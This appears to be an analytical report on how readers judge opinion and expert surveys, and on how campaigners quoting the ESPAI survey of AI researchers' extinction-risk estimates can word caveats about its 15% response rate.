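People also judge a poll by whether its results agree with their own views. Madson and Hillygus (2019), in *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, showed 600 Americans a poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. In one version 61% supported the policy and 34% opposed it, in another the numbers were reversed, and in a third the public was almost evenly split. The description of the method was the same in all three. When the majority agreed with them, supporters and opponents each rated the poll as more credible than the other side did, by two to three points on a thirteen-point scale. When the poll was nearly tied, the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly.

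A second experiment, with 1,448 people in October 2016, used an election poll. When the poll gave Hillary Clinton a nine-point lead, her supporters rated it about three steps more credible than Donald Trump's supporters did. When the lead was one point, the difference again disappeared.

Madson and Hillygus attribute this to motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting evidence that supports one's views and finding fault with evidence that doesn't. They argue that their design rules out ordinary updating on new information, but it may not do so completely, because they randomised the poll's result but not what each person expected the public to think. Someone who believes, from conversations with friends, that about 30% of the public wants a register has good reason to suspect an error in a poll result of 61%. If people overestimate how many others agree with them, this would produce the same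 pattern without any desire to protect an opinion.

The same doubt applies to the other experiments on agreement, but they all found that people tend to trust a poll more when they agree with its result. When Kuru and colleagues showed 1,211 Americans polls on gun control and abortion, participants' existing attitudes were the strongest influence on how credible they found the results. Stefkovics and Kmetty found that agreeing with a result on immigration raised Americans' trust by about 1.4 points, more than increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 did. In Germany, when the reported support for European integration rose from the lowest figure shown to 59%, trust fell by about 0.6 points among integration's firmest opponents and rose by about 0.5 among its firmest supporters.

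These results show that agreement matters, but not how people use information about a survey's method. A fair-minded reader would mark down a survey with a 20% response rate whatever it found, while a biased reader would mention the response rate only when the result was unwelcome.

#### When readers use the response rate

Holbrook and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They reanalysed three experiments in which telephone interviewers described invented polls to about 2,100 people in Ohio between 1997 and 2000. The polls were about school vouchers, a handgun ban and the state lottery. The interviewers gave a participation rate of 80% or 20% in the first experiment, 70% or 30% in the second, and 55% or 45% in the third. The descriptions also varied in the poll's result, several other features, and whether the result or the methods came first. Respondents said how accurate they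 thought the poll was and whether elected officials should consider it.

Holbrook and colleagues combined a poll's participation rate, sample size, sampling method, sponsor and polling organisation into an index of quality. Across all respondents, the index had no effect on how accurate they thought the poll was or on whether they said officials should consider it. Agreeing with the poll's result raised perceived accuracy slightly, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised by about half the odds that respondents would say officials should consider the poll.

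Among college graduates, poll quality did matter, especially to those who heard a result they disliked before learning how the poll was done. In that group, perceived accuracy was 0.33 higher for the best possible survey than for the worst. Quality had no significant effect on perceived accuracy among graduates who liked the result or heard the methods first. Participation rate makes up about a fifth of the quality index, so if all five features influenced people equally, going from 20% to 80% would raise perceived accuracy by about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the distance between "fairly accurate" and "quite accurate".

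The graduates who disliked the result still rated the good surveys as more accurate than the bad ones, so they weren't just looking for excuses to reject it. The bias was that graduates examined the methods closely only when the result was unwelcome. This explanation fits the data well, but the key comparison rests on 133 people and an interaction between four variables, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The respondents also heard the descriptions once, over the telephone, and couldn't go back to check the methods as a reader can.

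The German experiment gives only partial support. Stadtmüller and colleagues conclude that agreement with the result predicts trust better among less sophisticated people, who make little use of methodological details. But their test for a difference in the effect of agreement was far from significant. More sophisticated people used the details more but don't seem to have been much less biased. Holbrook and colleagues note that in the study by Kuru, Pasek and Traugott, people with more political knowledge were the most ready to disbelieve polls that contradicted their views.

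### Readers who worry about AI and readers who don't

Suppose people respond to a survey of AI researchers as they do to an opinion poll. Readers who already worry about AI will then find the headline percentage credible, and disclosing the response rate will barely change their view of it. Readers who don't worry will trust the figure less, even without a caveat. The well-educated among them will pay the most attention to the response rate, particularly if it comes after the figure, as it does in most messages.

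The average effect of a caveat could therefore be misleading. A campaign that tested its message on its own mailing list might conclude that disclosure does no harm, when the same caveat could noticeably weaken belief in the number among the sceptics it wants to persuade. But those sceptics are also the readers most likely to give credit for good methods. Facts such as ESPAI's 95% completion rate, or an invitation that didn't mention risk, would probably make little difference to people who are already convinced, but might regain some trust among those who aren't.

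These predictions are less certain for a survey of researchers than for an opinion poll. Readers learn from a poll whether other citizens agree with them, and from ESPAI whether people with relevant knowledge do. Some readers may find the researchers' views harder to dismiss, and others may find them more threatening. The result is also harder to classify as welcome or unwelcome. If 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, 62% gave less, which could comfort a reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated. In both of Madson and Hillygus's experiments, bias in judging credibility appeared only when the poll had a clear winner.

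Readers' reactions may also depend on how political the topic is. Traugott (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Poll Results Don't Necessarily Depend on Data Quality*, notes that most of this research used heavily political surveys, and that motivated reasoning may be weaker or absent elsewhere. He also reports that it seems stronger among more polarised people and among conservatives. Readers with no settled opinion on AI risk might have no motive to favour either conclusion. They would then be more like the participants in the eye-protection experiments, who reacted to a label about something they had seldom argued over.

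None of the poll experiments measured concern about a danger. The closest is Madson and Hillygus's election study, which measured enthusiasm for a candidate. After seeing Clinton far ahead, both Clinton's and Trump's supporters became more enthusiastic about their own candidate, compared with people who preferred neither. If AI surveys worked the same way, the headline figure would increase concern among people who were already worried and reduce it among those who had already decided the worried were wrong, with or without a caveat. The evidence for this prediction is weak, since other researchers have looked for such polarisation and not found it.

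### Whether 15% sounds worse than it is

A reader who trusts a survey less after seeing its response rate may have assumed that the survey was sound and then learned that it might not be. In that case, the whole loss of trust is deserved. But the reader may instead not know what response rate is normal, compare 15% with 100% or with election turnout, and conclude that the surveyors failed. Some of the loss of trust is then undeserved.

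The eye-protection experiments favour the first explanation, since people who read nothing about the quality of the evidence seemed to assume it was fairly good. The German results count against a simple version of the second. If unfamiliarity made low response rates alarming, the least sophisticated readers should have reacted most, but they hardly reacted at all, perhaps because a number people can't interpret has no effect on them.

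But the German participants read four descriptions in a row, so from the second onwards they could compare response rates, which someone reading a single article about AI can't do. The study also defined sophistication as education and interest in Europe, not knowledge of surveys. Educated readers may know only the rule of thumb that a low response rate is bad, which is a poor guide to how biased a survey is. Stadtmüller and colleagues themselves warn that relying on response rate and sample size can mislead. The strong reaction of sophisticated readers could therefore be an overreaction.

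The evidence that readers misjudge how much to doubt a finding is stronger than the evidence that they are wrong to doubt it at all. Readers have treated evidence of unknown quality as if it were poor, and have trusted large samples despite problems that size doesn't fix. Many also fail to take in what a caveat says. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in which only 37% of Americans correctly judged how uncertain the benefit of wearing glasses was after reading a plain-language statement about it, compared with 21% of those who read no statement. In Norway the shares were 53% and 42%. The standard wording that medical reviewers use to grade evidence helped somewhat in the United States and not at all in Norway. Some readers who lose trust after reading a caveat may therefore have noticed only that it sounded like a warning.

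#### What readers think is normal

None of the experiments on survey credibility asked people what response rate they expect, which would be the obvious way to choose between the two explanations. Stadtmüller and colleagues say that public understanding of survey methods is limited, so few people could probably give a realistic answer. Silber, Langfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Climate and Trust in Scientific Surveys*, list falling response rates among the concerns that have accompanied a decline in public confidence since the 1940s. That could mean people have heard that rates are falling but don't know how low they now are.

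Response rates that were once realistic are now far too much to expect. The Ohio telephone surveys that Holbrook and colleagues reanalysed had response rates of 40% to 50%. For their 2023 experiments on trust in surveys, Stefkovics and Kmetty invited 11,091 members of a Hungarian panel, and 977 of them (8.8%) started. In the United States, 1,085 of 14,009 (7.7%) started. The article gives the US rate as 12.9%, but 12.9 is the number of people invited for each one who took part. Rates from volunteer panels aren't strictly comparable with ESPAI's, because panel members had already agreed to receive surveys. That should make them more willing to answer, but ESPAI's rate was still higher.

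#### Adding a comparison figure

A writer could supply the missing context by adding the usual response rate for surveys of this kind, such as the roughly 10% that Grace and colleagues cite for mailings as large as ESPAI's. This should restore some trust among readers who distrust a 15% rate because it is unfamiliar. It should change little for readers who worry that non-respondents may hold different opinions, since they still wouldn't know what those people think.

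None of these experiments tested a sentence about typical response rates. The most relevant result comes from a later study by Kuru, Pasek and Traugott, which Stefkovics and Kmetty describe. Participants saw two polls on the 2016 presidential election, of either similar or different quality. Better-educated people identified the good poll more accurately. Less-educated people, who usually make little use of details about method, showed less bias towards their own candidate when the polls differed in quality. Having a second poll for comparison seems to help people use those details. But a single sentence about typical response rates gives readers much less to work with than two complete polls.

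A comparison with similar surveys could also restore too much trust. It can show that AI Impacts did at least as well as could be expected, which is relevant to trust in the source, but it can't show that the result is accurate. Readers who take "typical" to mean "reliable" would regain trust in the number that they had been right to lose. They might equally decide that all large surveys are worthless. The effect would also depend heavily on which comparison the writer chose. ESPAI's 15% looks high beside that 10% but low beside the 26% median for surveys of all sizes, although the chance that worried researchers were more willing to respond is the same either way.

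## Volunteering the caveat or leaving it to critics

Most of the experiments described so far compared a number with a caveat to the same number without one. Readers who weren't shown the caveat had no other way to learn of the weakness, but readers of a message about AI risk do. AI Impacts publishes ESPAI's response rate, so a critic can find it in minutes. A writer who omits it risks having readers hear it from someone hostile.

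Lawyers face the same choice when they know something damaging about their own case, and Stanchi (2008) describes their long dispute about it in *Playing with Fire*. Some follow "sponsorship theory" and argue that jurors expect advocates to present their best case, so jurors will conclude that a damaging fact must be important if the side it hurts volunteers it. Others reply that volunteering the fact makes the lawyer more credible and lets her explain it before her opponent does. After reviewing research on persuasion, Stanchi concludes that advocates generally do better to raise a weakness early and rebut it in depth, but may do better to keep quiet if their rebuttal is weak.

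In the British COVID-19 experiments, readers treated evidence of unknown quality much like poor evidence, which gives some support to sponsorship theory. The case for volunteering a weakness depends on what readers would otherwise hear and who would tell them.

### Answering an objection or only mentioning it

Communication researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the arguments in its favour, and two-sided if it also discusses arguments against. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe separated two-sided messages that refute the opposing arguments from those that only mention them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises the results. In 42 studies, messages that refuted objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages (*r* = 0.08, where *r* is the correlation between message type and persuasion). In 65 studies, messages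 that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages (*r* = −0.05). On topics other than advertising, refuting objections also made the source more credible, while only mentioning them did not change credibility.

A writer who says only that "the response rate was 15%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond" has raised an objection without answering it. The writer could answer it by adding that the invitation didn't mention risk, or that the share of worried researchers would still be about a quarter if they had been twice as likely as others to respond.

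Volunteering a caveat is only slightly more likely to help if the writer also answers it. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) report 107 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average effect was almost exactly zero (*r* = −0.002), as one would expect if the gains from answering objections and the losses from merely mentioning them cancel out. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the effect of a new pair of messages would fall, runs from −0.28 to 0.27, so any particular caveat could help or hurt by much more than the averages suggest. Across 30 kinds of choice in message design, they found that taking account of circumstances seldom made the effects much more predictable.

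These comparisons may also understate the value of disclosure, because they set a two-sided message against silence rather than against an opponent's attack.

### Being first with one's own bad news

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people reveal damaging information about themselves or their clients before someone else does. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 students one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out a damaging piece of evidence about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence revealed it first. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, a later study of mock jurors by Dolnik, Case and Williams, found that the tactic worked even when the side disclosing the evidence didn't play it down.

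That result can be consistent with O'Keefe's finding that a bare mention does harm, because a mention can be worse than silence but still better than letting an opponent reveal the fact.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of recent experiments. In six experiments, 1,573 Canadian and Spanish undergraduates read about a politician who had accepted improper financial support or a doctor who had failed a patient. Either the offender or a third party revealed the offence. In the main experiment, students rated the politician's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when an oversight committee announced that his team had taken a prohibited donation, and at 4.75 when he announced it himself. The rating rose to 5.63 when he also explained why he was coming forward, and to 5.73 when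 he described how his team had discovered the donation.

Across the six experiments, coming forward first raised trustworthiness by *r* = 0.13, credibility by 0.09 and perceived expertise by 0.08. Explaining the confession raised trustworthiness further and did not raise perceived expertise further. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report 0.13 for the further gain in trustworthiness too, but its test statistic is only about half as large as the one for coming forward, so the gain was probably nearer 0.07.

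The six experiments show that confessing is better than being exposed, but not that it is better than the offence staying secret, because none of them included a group in which nobody revealed it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Krylova and others in which people who confessed gained more credibility when a third party was unlikely to have found them out. A writer who discloses mainly as a precaution may therefore get less credit for candour when exposure is likely, which is when they most need the protection. The response rate of a published survey is hardly secret, so a writer can expect little credit for revealing it.

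A campaign may have another disadvantage, because readers of an appeal about AI risk usually know that it is trying to persuade them. *Weathering the crisis* (2016), which tested consumers' reactions to an organisation's crisis, found that stealing thunder was effective when participants were not explicitly aware of the message's persuasive intent. In another mock-jury experiment, the tactic reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who had little opportunity to think hard about the case, and it seemed to work by making the source look credible. Kotowski, in a thesis on the tactic, describes the earlier findings as commonly inconsistent.

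A low response rate is also closer to an ordinary limitation of a scientific study than to an illegal donation, because nobody has done anything wrong.

### Who states a study's limitations

News reports routinely leave out research caveats, as Jakob Jensen notes in *Simplifying Science* (2007), his dissertation on coverage of cancer research. In an experiment published in 2008, he tested whether it matters who states such limitations. He had 601 people read news stories about cancer studies, some of which attributed a study's limitations either to the scientists who had done the research or to unaffiliated scientists. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the story gave the limitations, and more when those limitations came from the scientists who had done the research.

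The second result suggests that a writer should attribute the caveat to AI Impacts, which lists non-response bias among the limitations of its survey. Readers might then see both the surveyors and the writer as candid. However, the outside scientists in Jensen's stories were not trying to discredit the research. A hostile critic could do more damage, so the experiment may underestimate the advantage of disclosing the caveat first.

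Later results have been less consistent. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues gave 1,082 people news stories with or without limitations. Those who read the limitations were less fatalistic. A related experiment found that stating limitations had no overall effect. The gain in trust that Jensen found in 2008 is encouraging, but a writer shouldn't count on it.

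### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested how people respond to an announcement after learning that it was too optimistic. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was "60% effective" and would significantly reduce infections. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put its effectiveness nearer to 40%.

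At first the two groups trusted the representative equally (*d* = 0.01) and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the confident announcement. They ended up trusting the representative less than the other group did (*d* = 0.34) and thought the vaccine less effective (*d* = 0.22). Their willingness to have it also fell more, but the resulting difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.20).

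In the experiment, disclosure did no harm at first and helped later. But the confident announcement was also less accurate. The new figure was 20 points below its claim and only 10 points below the bottom of the cautious one's range, so readers may have punished the confident speaker partly for being further from the truth. The cautious announcement also combined a range, an explanation and softer promises, and the experiment can't show which of them helped. Participants read the bad news almost immediately, although the story placed it a week later. In real life, many would have forgotten the original wording by then.

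Findings in other fields are similar but not uniform. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which people judged intelligence forecasters after an attack had occurred, and found them more credible if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. Another study found no such difference for geological forecasts. In a third, investors lost trust in financial forecasters who had been wrongly precise, but did not withdraw their money. Being exposed may therefore damage trust in the source more than it changes what people do.

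The evidence from real campaigns is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61% of those felt important information had been missing. People who already distrust a vaccine may blame the communication, so their answers don't show that the omissions caused their scepticism.

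A critic of an AI survey is also unlikely to have a corrected figure, whereas in the vaccine experiment better research had replaced the first number. Pointing out ESPAI's response rate shows only that the true share of worried researchers is uncertain. Readers could therefore lose less trust, or more if they feel that the writer hid something.

### How "half of AI researchers" spread in 2023

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction came from 162 answers to one question in the 2022 ESPAI. The Warp News article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) describes how it spread. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made it the main argument of a popular talk. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in Time, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the survey in the New York Times, referring to "over 700 top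 academics".

Each version changed the survey's result in a different way. Harris kept the idea that extinction would follow from an inability to control AI, but called the respondents "AI researchers" and left out the alternative of severe disempowerment. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so his sentence describes the general question about extinction. The median answer to that question was 5% among 149 people, so fewer than half of them gave 10% or more. Tegmark's claim would therefore have been wrong even if he had included a response rate. Harari's figure was the number of people who answered any part of the survey, and "top academics" is a generous description of everyone with a paper at either of two conferences.

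Sundin was partly right. He noticed that the claim rested on the more alarming of two similar questions, and that the respondents weren't a representative sample of AI researchers. He also pointed out that, of the 559 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 20% gave at least even odds to an extremely good outcome and 9% gave at least even odds to an extremely bad one. Advocates had left this out, but it doesn't contradict their claim, because a researcher can give 60% to an extremely good outcome and 10% to a catastrophe.

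His main argument, however, was that the question had a 4% response rate, which counts people who never saw the question as refusing to answer. He also called the 22% answer rate among the 738 respondents low, but that figure merely reflects the random assignment of questions.

This error shows that a critic may make a weakness sound worse than it is. Disclosure could reduce that risk, a benefit that the stealing-thunder experiments didn't measure because the offence in them was the same whoever revealed it. If Harris and Tegmark had stated that 17% of those invited took the survey and that a random subset of them saw this question, the 4% figure would have been harder to present as a discovery.

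One online discussion of Tegmark's article shows how answering a criticism can help. A reader called his claim misleading because it was true only of respondents, who were 17% of those invited. After another reader mentioned the steps the surveyors had taken against bias, the reply was that this made the result seem more representative. One exchange can't establish how common that reaction is, but the research on two-sided messages would predict it.

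### The dispute in 2024 and 2025

When the results of the larger 2023 survey appeared in January 2024, many headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American soon published a critical article that focused on the survey's funding and the framing of its questions.

The complaint about funding was accurate, since AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the effective altruism movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI regulation, and that "backlash is coming". Her criticism is of the movement's influence and doesn't show that any figure in the survey is wrong. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that such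 criticism was "probably hard to head off", but that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts added that it could easily find funding for such work, so it had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that funders bought the result, but a less convincing one to the suspicion that the surveyors already shared their funders' outlook and chose their questions accordingly.

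Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist. He was right about the question on long-run outcomes, which produced the 38% figure. But the three extinction questions, which were about "future AI advances" or failure to control future AI systems, didn't include that assumption, and the shares giving at least a 10% chance were higher, at 41% to 51%. The assumption therefore can't explain most of the alarm. Tim van Erven's complaint that the survey included no mechanism for extinction is fair for two of these questions, but the third was about loss of control, though only in general terms.

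Dietterich also doubted that respondents had made a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts largely agrees, calling the forecasts rough estimates and saying there is little reason to think them highly reliable. It defends the survey by arguing that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, and that researchers' guesses are often better than those of whoever makes the decisions.

The FAQ mostly corrects misreadings. Some critics, for example, thought sceptics had quit the survey in disgust at its focus on extinction. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The correction is useful, but it appeared more than two years after the "half" claim had become popular.

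Nobody seems to have measured how this dispute affected readers' trust or concern. The criticism was published, but that doesn't show how many people who had heard the original claim also heard the criticism, or whether they changed their minds.

### Why the 97% figure on climate change survived a similar attack

Climate campaigners have long relied on a figure from an expert survey that had a similar weakness. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, published by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman in 2009, reported a survey of Earth scientists that 3,146 of the 10,257 people invited (31%) answered. Of all respondents, 82% agreed that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) agreed.

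Critics objected that Doran and Zimmerman's famous percentage rested on fewer than 80 people out of more than 10,000. Like Sundin's 4%, this objection treats everyone outside a subgroup as if they had failed to answer. But Doran and Zimmerman chose their subgroup by expertise, so a critic could reasonably ask whether they had defined expertise in a way that favoured the result. That complaint doesn't apply to ESPAI, because AI Impacts assigned its subgroup at random.

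The climate figure was much less vulnerable to self-selection because it was nearly unanimous. If specialists who agreed had been three times as likely to respond as those who didn't, the true share would still have been about 93%. The 82% among all respondents would fall to 60%, still a majority. The same ratio would reduce ESPAI's highest figure from 51% to 26%. Some of ESPAI's other results are sturdier. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), 69% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research more priority. If people with that view had been twice as likely to respond as others, the true share would still be 53%.

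Studies that didn't rely on questionnaires also supported the 97% figure. In 2004 Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus. In 2010 William Anderegg and colleagues used publication records and public statements to classify 1,372 climate researchers, and found that 97% to 98% of the most active accepted that humans were causing warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues rated nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest attributed it to humans. Critics attacked these studies too, especially for excluding papers that took no position. But a flaw in how Cook rated abstracts can't explain why Doran and Zimmerman's survey of specialists also found 97% agreement.

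Surveys of AI researchers don't have this kind of support. Several teams have run them and generally found that a substantial minority take catastrophe seriously, but all of them depend on who chooses to reply. Counting papers wouldn't help much, since the likelihood of extinction is irrelevant to most machine learning papers. Signed statements can't settle the question either, because they don't show what proportion of researchers agree.

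Changing how the question is asked has even produced very different answers. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, this has happened only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This reply has some merit, but people working on climate change don't have to explain a discrepancy that large.

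An advocate could therefore disclose the weakness of the 2009 climate survey and answer it by citing the other studies. But an advocate who discloses ESPAI's response rate has little to cite beyond the survey's own checks, which support saying "a substantial minority" but not "half".

### How likely exposure has to be

The experiments allow a rough estimate of when disclosure protects trust in the source. Let *c* be the trust a caveat costs among readers who would never have heard the criticism, and *s* the trust it saves among those who do hear it. If a proportion *e* of readers hear it, disclosure pays when *es* is greater than (1 − *e*)*c*, which means when

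> *e* > *c* / (*c* + *s*)

In the British experiments on official statistics, an explicit caveat lowered trust in the source by *d* = 0.21. In the vaccine experiment, caution left trust 0.34 higher after the bad news. With those values, disclosure raises trust on balance if more than 38% of readers will hear the criticism. The twelve-country study found a smaller drop of 0.09, which lowers the threshold to 21%. If a caveat doesn't reduce trust at first, as in the vaccine experiment, disclosure raises trust on balance whenever there is any chance that readers will hear the criticism.

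These thresholds combine experiments on different subjects, so they show how the decision works but don't establish the threshold for a message about AI. They also apply only to trust in the source. A caveat usually reduces trust in the number more than trust in the source, and none of the experiments measured how well volunteering a caveat protects trust in the number when critics later attack the survey.

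Some audiences are more likely than others to hear criticism of the response rate. Someone testifying to a parliamentary committee or debating a sceptic should expect the other side to raise it. Most people who see a leaflet or a short video will probably never read a critique of it, even if several exist, so a caveat may give no protection against critics. A writer who thinks these people should still know the response rate needs a different reason for telling them, which is that they would otherwise take the figure to describe AI researchers in general.

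## Writing the caveat

Professional codes for pollsters and journalists support telling readers whom a survey figure describes, but they require less disclosure about response rates than one might expect.

### What the professional codes require

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires survey researchers to publish a dozen items as soon as they release results. These include the sponsor, the exact wording of the questions, the population, the dates, any payment to participants, the number of responses and a general statement of the study's limitations. The response rate isn't on the list. Researchers only have to provide the counts needed to compute it, within 30 days of a request. Members of AAPOR's Transparency Initiative promise to publish such details with every report, but their checklist, in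 AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, has eleven items from the 2021 code and doesn't include the response rate either.

The code is stricter about claims. Researchers may apply their results to a broader population only as far as the sampling frame and methods warrant, and must accurately describe any research by others that they cite, including its methodology. A press release about "38% of AI researchers" would therefore break the code more clearly than one about "38% of respondents" that left out the 15%. Campaigners who quote a survey usually aren't survey researchers and haven't signed the code, but its rule about citing other people's work fits their situation well.

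Newsrooms have rules for citing surveys. The Associated Press (AP) stylebook, in an extract reprinted in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*, requires journalists to inspect a poll's methodology rigorously and says that a poll isn't news merely because it exists. According to HuffPost's *5 Tips For Reading The Polls Like A Pro*, AP also tells its journalists to ask whether the results probably reflect the opinion of the group surveyed. The BBC's *Statistics, data, polls and surveys* allows surveys only where it is possible to give the relevant context, caveats and limitations. The audience must also be able to tell whether a survey is representative or, for example, self-selecting.

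ESPAI fits neither of those labels well. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach on a defined list, but the recipients chose whether to answer. The British Polling Council (2023) advises journalists to ignore any poll that anyone can choose to join, such as a question on a website, because they know nothing about who took part. That objection doesn't apply to ESPAI, whose organisers could compare respondents with non-respondents. Calling ESPAI "self-selecting" without further explanation would invite readers to class it with website polls.

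### Six steps

A writer can build the caveat in six steps. The table shows the words each step might add to the 38% figure from the 2023 survey and what supports the advice.

| Step | Words it adds | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit the claim to those who answered | "Of the researchers who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction." | Judgement |
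| 2. Name the population and date | "They had published at six leading AI venues and answered in October 2023." | Judgement |
| 3. Give the response rate | "The response rate was 15%." | Judgement; experiments on other surveys show a possible cost |
| 4. Say which way bias could run, and what checks exist | "Worried researchers may have been likelier to respond, although the invitation didn't mention risk." | Experiments on answering objections, with small effects |
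| 5. Give a range, if one is defensible | "If they were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 23%." | Experiments on ranges of a different kind |
| 6. Say what conclusion survives | "That would still be a substantial minority." | Judgement |

"Who answered" adds only two words and is always accurate. The usual alternative, "of researchers surveyed", is ambiguous because it could include people who received the survey and ignored it. One objection is that every survey describes only those who answered, so experienced readers learn nothing from the phrase and others may read past it. No experiment seems to have tested whether readers notice it. Its practical advantage is that an editor short of space is less likely to cut it than a separate sentence about limitations, because it is in the same clause as the figure.

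Naming the population matters because "AI researchers" can mean quite different groups, and "experts" is even vaguer. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Outside a footnote, "researchers who had published at leading AI venues" is a reasonable compromise, since a list of conference names would mean little to most readers. The choice of population can also introduce bias. A commenter on Grace's forum post about the survey pointed out that people who become AI researchers tend to think AI is promising, which would be true even if everyone responded. Giving the year adds only one word and stops readers from treating an answer from 2023 as a current opinion. It can make the evidence look old, but that is accurate by the end of 2026, and the share had already fallen by ten points between the 2022 and 2023 editions.

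Readers can't judge a warning about non-response without knowing whether 15% or 85% answered. Printing the response rate may reduce trust, especially among educated readers, without telling anyone how wrong the survey's figure is, but leaving it out because informed readers might use it would be hard to defend. The rate should appear without "only", which implies that it is too low. A longer text can fairly compare the rate with those of similar surveys, provided the writer doesn't treat "typical" as meaning "accurate".

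A caveat that names the direction of the bias, such as "worried researchers may have been likelier to respond", can sound like a finding. The direction isn't established, because AI safety researchers were keen to respond but people who had studied in Asia responded less, and these influences would bias the result in opposite directions. "May" is accurate, and a longer caveat can mention both influences. Research on two-sided messages favours answering the objection as well as raising it, but the answer has to bear on the figure quoted. ESPAI's stable median can't support a statement about the share of respondents giving 10% or more, so the vague invitation and the 95% completion rate are better answers.

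Stating which conclusions survive the caveat helps readers apply it. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, it would still be true that "a substantial minority" are worried, but "half" would no longer hold. Paul Christiano argued in the forum discussion that non-response also interferes less with comparisons between questions. For example, ESPAI's respondents expressed more concern about misinformation than about AI escaping human control. If people worried about losing control were over-represented, a perfect sample would probably show an even wider gap. The risk is that writers will declare that whatever they wanted to say has survived. A good check is to also name a conclusion that doesn't, as in "the survey can't show that half the field is worried."

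### From a warning to a range

A warning about self-selection gives the direction of a possible error but not its size. To estimate the size, the writer can divide the reported odds by the lowest and highest plausible values of the selection ratio. For the 38% figure, ratios of two-thirds and 2 give 48% and 23%.

The range depends entirely on the two ratios, so they have to appear in the same sentence:

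> If researchers this worried were between two-thirds as likely and twice as likely as others to respond, their share of everyone invited would be between 23% and 48%.

A reader who thinks a ratio of 3 is possible can then redo the calculation and get 17%. "Allowing for non-response, between 23% and 48%" would contain the same numbers but omit the assumption behind them, so that reader would not know what to dispute.

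The limits in this example are a judgement, since nobody has measured the ratio for opinions about extinction. They allow more room for the figure to be too alarming than too reassuring. That seems right for a writer using the figure to raise alarm, because writers should be stricter about errors that help their argument. Someone quoting the survey to reassure people would have reason to extend the range the other way.

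"23% to 48%" looks like a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of random samples. This range has no such percentage because its ends come from an argument about plausible behaviour. For surveys without random selection, AAPOR allows researchers to report precision only if they describe the underlying model, how they validated its assumptions and how they calculated the result. ESPAI isn't that kind of survey, but its selection range would fail this test because nobody has validated the ratio. A writer therefore shouldn't call the range a margin of error or print it with a "±" sign.

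Rounding the range to "from under a quarter to nearly half" makes it look a little less exact than two percentages would, though people may repeat only "nearly half." A short text is often better off with a single illustration, like the one in the table: "if they were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 23%." The "if" is hard to miss, and nobody will mistake one number for an interval. But a single illustration shows the error in only one direction, so a policy document should show both.

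A range built on a guess is still better than none, because without it readers have to guess the size of the error themselves, with less information than the writer has. In the British experiments, ranges also reduced trust less than verbal caveats did, and readers barely responded to how wide the ranges were. If the same holds for a range that rests on an assumption, a writer could assume a narrow range of ratios, gain the credibility that a range seems to bring, and expect few readers to object. This is a strong reason to print the ratios, even if the sentence becomes clumsier.

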